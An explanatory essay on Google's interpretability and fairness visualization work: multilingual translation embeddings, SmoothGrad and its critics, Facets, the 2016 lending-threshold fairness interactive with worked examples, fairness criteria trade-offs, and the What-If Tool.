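| Zero-shot, trained on English–Portuguese and English–Spanish in both directions | 24.75 |
| Zero-shot, trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |

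Zero-shot translation was clearly worse than going through English, but Johnson and colleagues had expected it not to work at all. Its success suggested that the network might have learned an interlingua, a representation of meaning independent of any particular language. Designers of translation systems had pursued that idea for decades.

To look for one, the team took a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and 74 sentences that existed in all three languages. They had the network translate each version into the other two languages, which made 444 translations. At each step of a translation, the network combines its encodings of the source words into a long list of numbers. The team plotted all 9,978 of these lists in the Embedding Projector with t-SNE, using one colour for each of the 74 sentences. The points formed clusters of a single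 colour. One cluster contained the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, with all three source languages mixed together.

This is a fairly safe use of t-SNE, because it relies on which points are neighbours and ignores the size and spacing of the clusters. The neighbouring points are good evidence that this network represented these sentences in similar ways across languages. Shared meaning may not fully explain this, though. The stratosphere sentence contains the figures 10km and 50km, and Johnson and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that numbers and names often look the same in Japanese and Korean text.

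Their other picture shows the network trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. Many of its zero-shot translations lie in a large, separate region, and these tended to be worse. The team also measured how far each zero-shot translation lay from a translation of the same sentence in a trained direction. This distance had a correlation of −0.42 with the BLEU score, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. They measured the distances in the original 1,024 dimensions, so t-SNE could not have distorted them.

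Johnson and colleagues say in the abstract only that their analysis "hints" at a universal interlingua. In the conclusion, they write that such models learn one "between all involved language pairs", but their own Portuguese–Spanish visualization contradicts this.

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues at Google later checked a much larger network in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019), using a measure of similarity that does not depend on a flat map. They compared 103 languages on nearly 3,000 sentences with the same meanings. The languages clustered by family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbours, even though the Serbian text was in Cyrillic script and the Croatian in Roman.

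When the network translated into English, the source languages became more alike in the later layers of the encoder, the part that processes the original sentence, but remained "far from perfectly aligned". The encoding of an English sentence also depended on the target language. A true interlingua would be the same whatever the target, so these networks had learned only a partial overlap, which was stronger between related languages. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) added an explicit language-neutral component to a translation network and reported significantly better zero-shot translation, which also suggests that the ordinary design had not fully developed an interlingua.

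### SmoothGrad and its critics

SmoothGrad, from June 2017, deals with a classifier's decision about a single image. An image classifier computes a score *S* for each class, such as "gazelle". For an image *x*, the sensitivity map *M*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x* gives, for each pixel, how fast the gazelle score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The map usually highlights parts of the gazelle, but it also highlights many pixels scattered across the picture.

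Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradients were jumping around over tiny distances. They altered an image too slightly for anyone to notice, and found that the classifier still got it right while the gradients changed a great deal. Their remedy was to add random noise to *n* copies of the image and average the maps:

smoothed map(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [*M*(*x* + *e*₁) + *M*(*x* + *e*₂) + … + *M*(*x* + *e*ₙ)]

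Each *e* is a fresh sample of noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values generally gave the best pictures, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

They judged the maps by eye, in a random sample of 200 images, because nobody knows what a correct map looks like. SmoothGrad's highlights stayed on the object much better than the raw gradients' did. That makes the map more convincing to a person, but the network may not be using the parts of the image that a person would. Smilkov and colleagues admit that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide part of what the network relied on.

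Been Kim, one of SmoothGrad's creators, co-authored two studies in 2018 that tested such maps without relying on taste. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained one network normally and another on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labeled 7. The second network had no true connection between digits and labels to learn, so a map that reflects what a network has learned should differ between the two.

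The raw gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially. Guided BackProp, a rival method that had produced the sharpest maps in the SmoothGrad comparison, still highlighted most of the digit. Its maps stayed almost the same even when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using any network. Researchers still run this kind of check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The check is good at exposing useless maps, but a method can pass it and still highlight the wrong pixels.

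Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, set a harder test. They blanked out the pixels that a method ranked as most important in every training and test image, then trained a new network on the result. If the method has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall further than when pixels are blanked at random. Images contain a lot of redundancy. With 90% of pixels blanked at random, a new network still classified 63.5% of test images correctly, compared with 76.7% for intact images.

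SmoothGrad as published did worse than a single unsmoothed map, and the single maps were no better than random. But a variant that squares each map before averaging did far better than random. The SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe this variant, but the team's released code used it by default, so people who downloaded the code may have been using a better method than the one they cited.

The squared version of SmoothGrad averages the squares of the gradients, which equals the square of their average plus their variance. If a pixel's gradient swings between strongly positive and strongly negative, the published version gives it a value near zero, while the squared version gives it a high one. VarGrad, a method that uses only the variance, also did well in the test. The fluctuations SmoothGrad was supposed to average away seem to contain much of the information about which pixels matter.

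The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of brightness an image can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range pixels.

### Facets and the launch of PAIR

Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced the initiative in *PAIR* on 10 July. They divided its work by audience: the engineers and researchers who build AI, professionals such as doctors and farmers who might use it in their jobs, and everyday users. The tools they released that day were for the engineers, while the group's 2016 interactive on fairness was for a wider public.

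The new tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, display the data engineers use to train a model. Overview summarises each column of a data set, so that missing or lopsided values stand out, and Dive lets the user sort and group examples. Wattenberg and Viégas argued that machine-learning engineers have to debug their data as well as their code. A picture of a trained network may show that it has learned something odd, but the cause is often in the training data.

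The Big Picture group's old site now carries a notice from Google that it is "no longer maintained" and directs visitors to PAIR's site. Google's *Code* page for the group lists the Graph Visualizer and the Embedding Projector as parts of TensorBoard, a dashboard for TensorFlow users, so their upkeep depends on that larger program. The Playground has its own website, and *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* includes a screenshot taken from it in 2025. Newer software can display larger sets of embeddings. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents an open-source viewer that can draw millions of points as the user explores them.

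## Explaining fairness with movable thresholds: the 2016 interactive with Moritz Hardt

The Big Picture group also made a page about fairness for readers who had never trained a model. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Moritz Hardt, then a research scientist at Google Brain, lets readers set a bank's lending rule. The page accompanies *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, a paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). Hardt announced the work in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* on 7 October 2016, nine months before PAIR launched, and directed readers to the page to try out the ideas.

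### What the reader moves

Each dot represents a simulated loan applicant, placed along a line by a credit score from 0 to 100. Dark dots are people who would repay the loan, and light dots are people who would default. In one diagram, a single cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. In the next, the groups overlap, which Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt say is far more common.

The reader then drags a black bar to set the cut-off. Everyone above it gets a loan, which makes the rule a threshold classifier. The counts of right and wrong decisions change as the bar moves. The TensorFlow Playground is also built on direct manipulation.

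Moving the threshold also changes a profit figure. The bank gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, the expected profit is 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*), or 1,000*p* − 700. Lending is profitable on average only when *p* is above 0.7, so the bank should turn down someone with a 60% chance of repaying, even though that person will probably repay. The most profitable threshold is therefore higher than the one that gets the most decisions right.

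The last diagram has two groups, blue and orange, each with its own cut-off. Both groups are equally likely to repay, but their scores are spread differently. Four buttons set the most profitable pair of cut-offs under different rules. "Max profit" adds no restriction, and "group unaware" requires the same cut-off for both groups. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay, so that the true positive rates match.

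### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and much simpler than those on the page. Each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay, and the bank can use only four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Blue accepted (repay + default) | Blue profit | Orange accepted (repay + default) | Orange profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 + 4 | $4,400 | 10 + 0 | $3,000 |
| 70 | 30 + 8 | $3,400 | 20 + 2 | $4,600 |
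| 65 | 31 + 10 | $2,300 | 30 + 5 | $5,500 |
| 60 | 32 + 11 | $1,900 | 32 + 6 | $5,400 |

Lowering the blue cut-off from 80 to 70 adds ten borrowers, of whom six repay. That is below 70%, so it costs the bank $1,000. Lowering the orange cut-off from 70 to 65 adds thirteen borrowers, of whom ten repay, and earns it $900. The four buttons would give these results:

| Strategy | Cut-offs, blue / orange | Loans, blue / orange | True positive rates, blue / orange | Total profit |
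|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 80 / 65 | 28 / 35 | 48% / 60% | $9,900 |
| Group unaware | 70 / 70 | 38 / 22 | 60% / 40% | $8,000 |
| Demographic parity | 70 / 60 | 38 / 38 | 60% / 64% | $8,800 |
| Equal opportunity | 70 / 65 | 38 / 35 | 60% / 60% | $8,900 |

Applying the same score threshold to everyone gives the orange group far fewer loans than the blue group, although its members repay just as often. Demographic parity gives both groups loans at the same rate, but blue applicants who would repay are still slightly less likely to get a loan than orange applicants who would. Equal opportunity makes the rate the same for those applicants in both groups.

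The page's captions are a little inconsistent, though. The one for maximum profit includes the objection that the groups have different cut-offs, "meaning they are held to different standards". The cut-offs also differ under demographic parity and equal opportunity, but those captions don't mention it. In the example, under equal opportunity, an orange applicant who scores 67 gets a loan and a blue applicant with the same score is refused.

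### How the paper finds the thresholds

Hardt, Price and Srebro leave the scoring system alone and adjust only the decisions made from it. For this they need to know how scores and repayment are distributed in each group. To satisfy equal opportunity, a program can pick a target true positive rate, find the cut-off in each group that achieves it, and work out the profit. The cost has a single low point as the target changes, so the program can home in on the best target quickly. If scores are finely graded, two fixed cut-offs are always enough. (With only four cut-offs an exact match is a matter of luck, or in this case of choosing the numbers.)

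The paper also defines a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires groups to have the same false positive rate as well, meaning the same share of would-be defaulters who get loans. A group's cut-off determines both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so matching both rates across groups usually requires some randomness in the lending decisions.

In the invented example, equal opportunity gives loans to 8 of the 50 blue defaulters but only 5 of the 50 orange ones. No pair of cut-offs gives both groups the same share of loans among repayers and also among defaulters, but a lottery can. The bank sets the blue cut-off at 80 and gives each orange applicant who scores 65 or more an 80% chance of a loan. On average it then accepts 24 orange repayers and 4 orange defaulters, the same as for the blue group. The bank randomly rejects some orange applicants who would repay because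 its score is worse at identifying blue repayers than orange ones. The expected profit is $8,800, only $100 less than under equal opportunity, but the true positive rate falls from 60% to 48% in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They counted someone as defaulting if a debt on any account went unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed lending was profitable when at least 82% of borrowers did not default.

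| Rule | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single cut-off, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting loans than others who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this. The profit figures are only illustrative, because Hardt and colleagues used the chance of defaulting on *any* account, which is much higher than the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan (18% versus about 2% at a common cut-off score of 620). They used the higher rate because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

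The interactive describes equal opportunity as "almost as profitable as demographic parity", but in the credit data it is far more profitable. Which is more profitable depends on the data. Demographic parity becomes expensive when one group repays more often than the other, because the bank must then refuse good risks in one group or accept bad ones in the other. This problem is one of the paper's main arguments against demographic parity, but the interactive doesn't show it because its groups repay equally often. Hardt makes this argument in his announcement with a medical example: heart failure is more common in men, so a good predictor of it should not flag men and women equally often.

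### Arguments over the criteria

Fairness criteria also conflict when groups repay at different rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers scores meant to be probabilities. Two reasonable demands on such scores are calibration and balance. Calibration means that in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 should repay. Balance means that repayers should have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and defaulters should have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.

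If a share *p* of a group repays, calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranged, this becomes *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too. But if half of one group repays and 80% of the other does, the right side is 1 for the first group and 4 for the second, which is a contradiction. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, because the rearrangement would require dividing by zero.

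This result means that a score can pass one sensible test of fairness and fail another even if nobody made a mistake. A bank can still provide equal opportunity by keeping a calibrated score and changing only its cut-offs. Choosing between fairness tests is a moral decision, and the interactive makes it look easier than it often is because its groups repay loans at equal rates.

Hardt and colleagues themselves raise a more basic difficulty. They describe two situations that produce identical statistics:

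- In one, the score combines an applicant's financial record with something like the language spoken at home, which reveals the applicant's group but says nothing else about repayment. This looks like profiling.
- In the other, the score is simply income. Income differs between the groups, and repayment depends on income alone.

Any test that uses only group, score and outcome must give the same result for both situations. The mathematical correction, shifting the score according to group, is also the same. In the first situation it removes the profiling, while in the second it is what the paper calls "corrective discrimination". The interactive shows only those three facts about each dot, so moving the thresholds cannot reveal which situation the bank is in. Hardt and colleagues reply that their criteria are meant to measure possible unfairness, and that meeting them proves nothing without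 investigating the particular case. That is sensible, but it makes equal opportunity a much weaker guarantee than its name suggests.

The law is another obstacle. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes decisions based openly on race, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral rule does unjustified harm to one group. Separate cut-offs by race would reduce disparate impact through disparate treatment. Regulators have also become less receptive to such measures. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special lending programs for underserved communities. New guidance forbids such programs, and some banks had already ended theirs, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026). These programs differ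 from the interactive's cut-offs, but a regulator who objects to them is unlikely to accept a lower passing score for one race.

The dispute is still in the courts. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued because the federal consumer-finance regulator had removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. The National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

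Hardt and colleagues partly answer the legal objection by recommending that the cut-offs be adjusted only when better data and a better score are no longer an option. If a score satisfied equalized odds by itself, one cut-off would work for everybody. They also argue that equal opportunity gives the bank a reason to look for such a score, because poor predictions about a small group now hurt the bank instead of the group's members. Ignoring race wouldn't provide that incentive, and other information can often stand in for race anyway.

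A loan can also hurt the person who gets it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), which Hardt co-wrote, considers how lending affects borrowers' credit scores. In the invented example, moving from maximum profit to equal opportunity gives loans to ten more blue applicants, six of whom repay and four of whom default. If a default lowers a score by more than one and a half times as much as a repayment raises it, the blue group's average score falls, even though the rule was adopted for the group's benefit.

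The 2018 paper proposes choosing the cut-off that most improves the group's average score. This means more loans than a profit-seeking bank would make, but none to people who are unlikely to benefit. The paper's model assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score on average, so it may understate the harm of caution, although the harm of wrongful refusals still appears as a growing gap between the groups. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) objects that earlier methods required a known formula for a decision's later effects. It proposes learning those effects from records of past decisions, which is more realistic but requires that such records exist.

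People who work on real products may not get as far as choosing a fairness criterion. One search engine showed advertisements for arrest records alongside names common among Black Americans, a case with no "qualified applicants" whose acceptance rates could be equalized. Even a bank has trouble calculating a true positive rate, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The interactive supplies this information by shading every dot dark or light, including those refused a loan. Hardt and colleagues were able to estimate it from people's other debts, but they warn that the record of outcomes may be unreliable or biased.

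### Whether people understand the criteria

Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt report no test of the interactive with readers, and nobody else appears to have published one. The nearest evidence is from two surveys that Saha, Schumann and colleagues reported in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020). They described each criterion as a rule that a manager had to follow, mostly in hiring, and asked nine questions about what it implied. One was whether demographic parity always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). In the first survey, the 147 people asked about demographic parity answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly.

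The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules, this time with pictures of accepted and rejected candidates. The hardest rule required equal false negative rates, meaning that the share of qualified men who miss out on a job should be the same as the share of qualified women who do. Scores for this rule were 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity, after allowing for education. Several people said they couldn't see why a manager would reject a qualified candidate at all.

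Equal false negative rates are mathematically the same as equal true positive rates, because every qualified person either gets the job or does not. So the hardest rule in the survey was the interactive's equal opportunity, stated in terms of the qualified people who are turned down. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt ask which qualified people get loans, which is probably easier to follow, but the survey did not test that wording. Saha and colleagues also had to discard many of their questions because the answers were inconsistent. They kept only four of the nine questions about the false-negative rule, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful.

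In the second survey, people's confidence that they understood a rule was unrelated to their scores, so enjoying the sliders and feeling that they understand would be poor evidence that people have learned. People who understood a rule better also tended to like it slightly less, so explaining a fairness criterion better may reduce support for it. The correlation was only −0.11, but it fits the first survey, where people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed averaged 5.5.

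### The What-If Tool

The interactive's successor, the What-If Tool, let people try the same buttons on their own models. Wexler announced it in *The What-If Tool* on 11 September 2018 as one of PAIR's additions to TensorBoard. In a 2019 paper also titled *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, say that one motivation was to generalize the work with Hardt.

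Users load a trained model and a set of examples, then set how heavily to weigh false positives against false negatives. The ratio for the interactive's bank would be 700 to 300. The tool can then find a single cut-off, the best separate cut-offs for each group, or cut-offs that satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. It adds a fifth choice, equal accuracy, and can divide people by two characteristics at once, such as sex and race. When the team used it on models that predict high incomes from census data, demographic parity raised the cut-off for men and lowered it for women.

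Even its makers had trouble wording the criteria. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would repay, the same share in each group get loans. A table in the 2019 paper instead defines it in terms of how many of the people "predicted as positive" are correct predictions, which is the share of borrowers who repay. In the invented example, that share is 79% for blue and 86% for orange under equal opportunity.

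The tool's other half lets users edit an example and see how the prediction changes, or find the most similar example that got a different result. The best-documented successes came from this half, and both were discoveries of bugs unrelated to fairness criteria. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that changing one feature never affected the predictions, and traced this to a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model. An engineer comparing two medical models found that the code had swapped patients' first and last measurements.

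Wexler and colleagues had hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil-society groups. Testing showed that few of them had a trained model and a data set to load, so the team settled for users with some experience of machine learning. The 2016 page had avoided this problem by supplying the data.

Google has largely stopped developing the What-If Tool. In November 2022 one of its developers told a user in Google's *What-If Tool* discussion group that there were "no plans to add new features such as this". According to TensorBoard's release notes, the plugin is now "unsupported" and redirects users to PAIR's Learning Interpretability Tool, which is for inspecting and debugging many kinds of model. The version for programmers' notebooks can still be downloaded from PyPI's *witwidget* page, where the latest release is 1.8.1.
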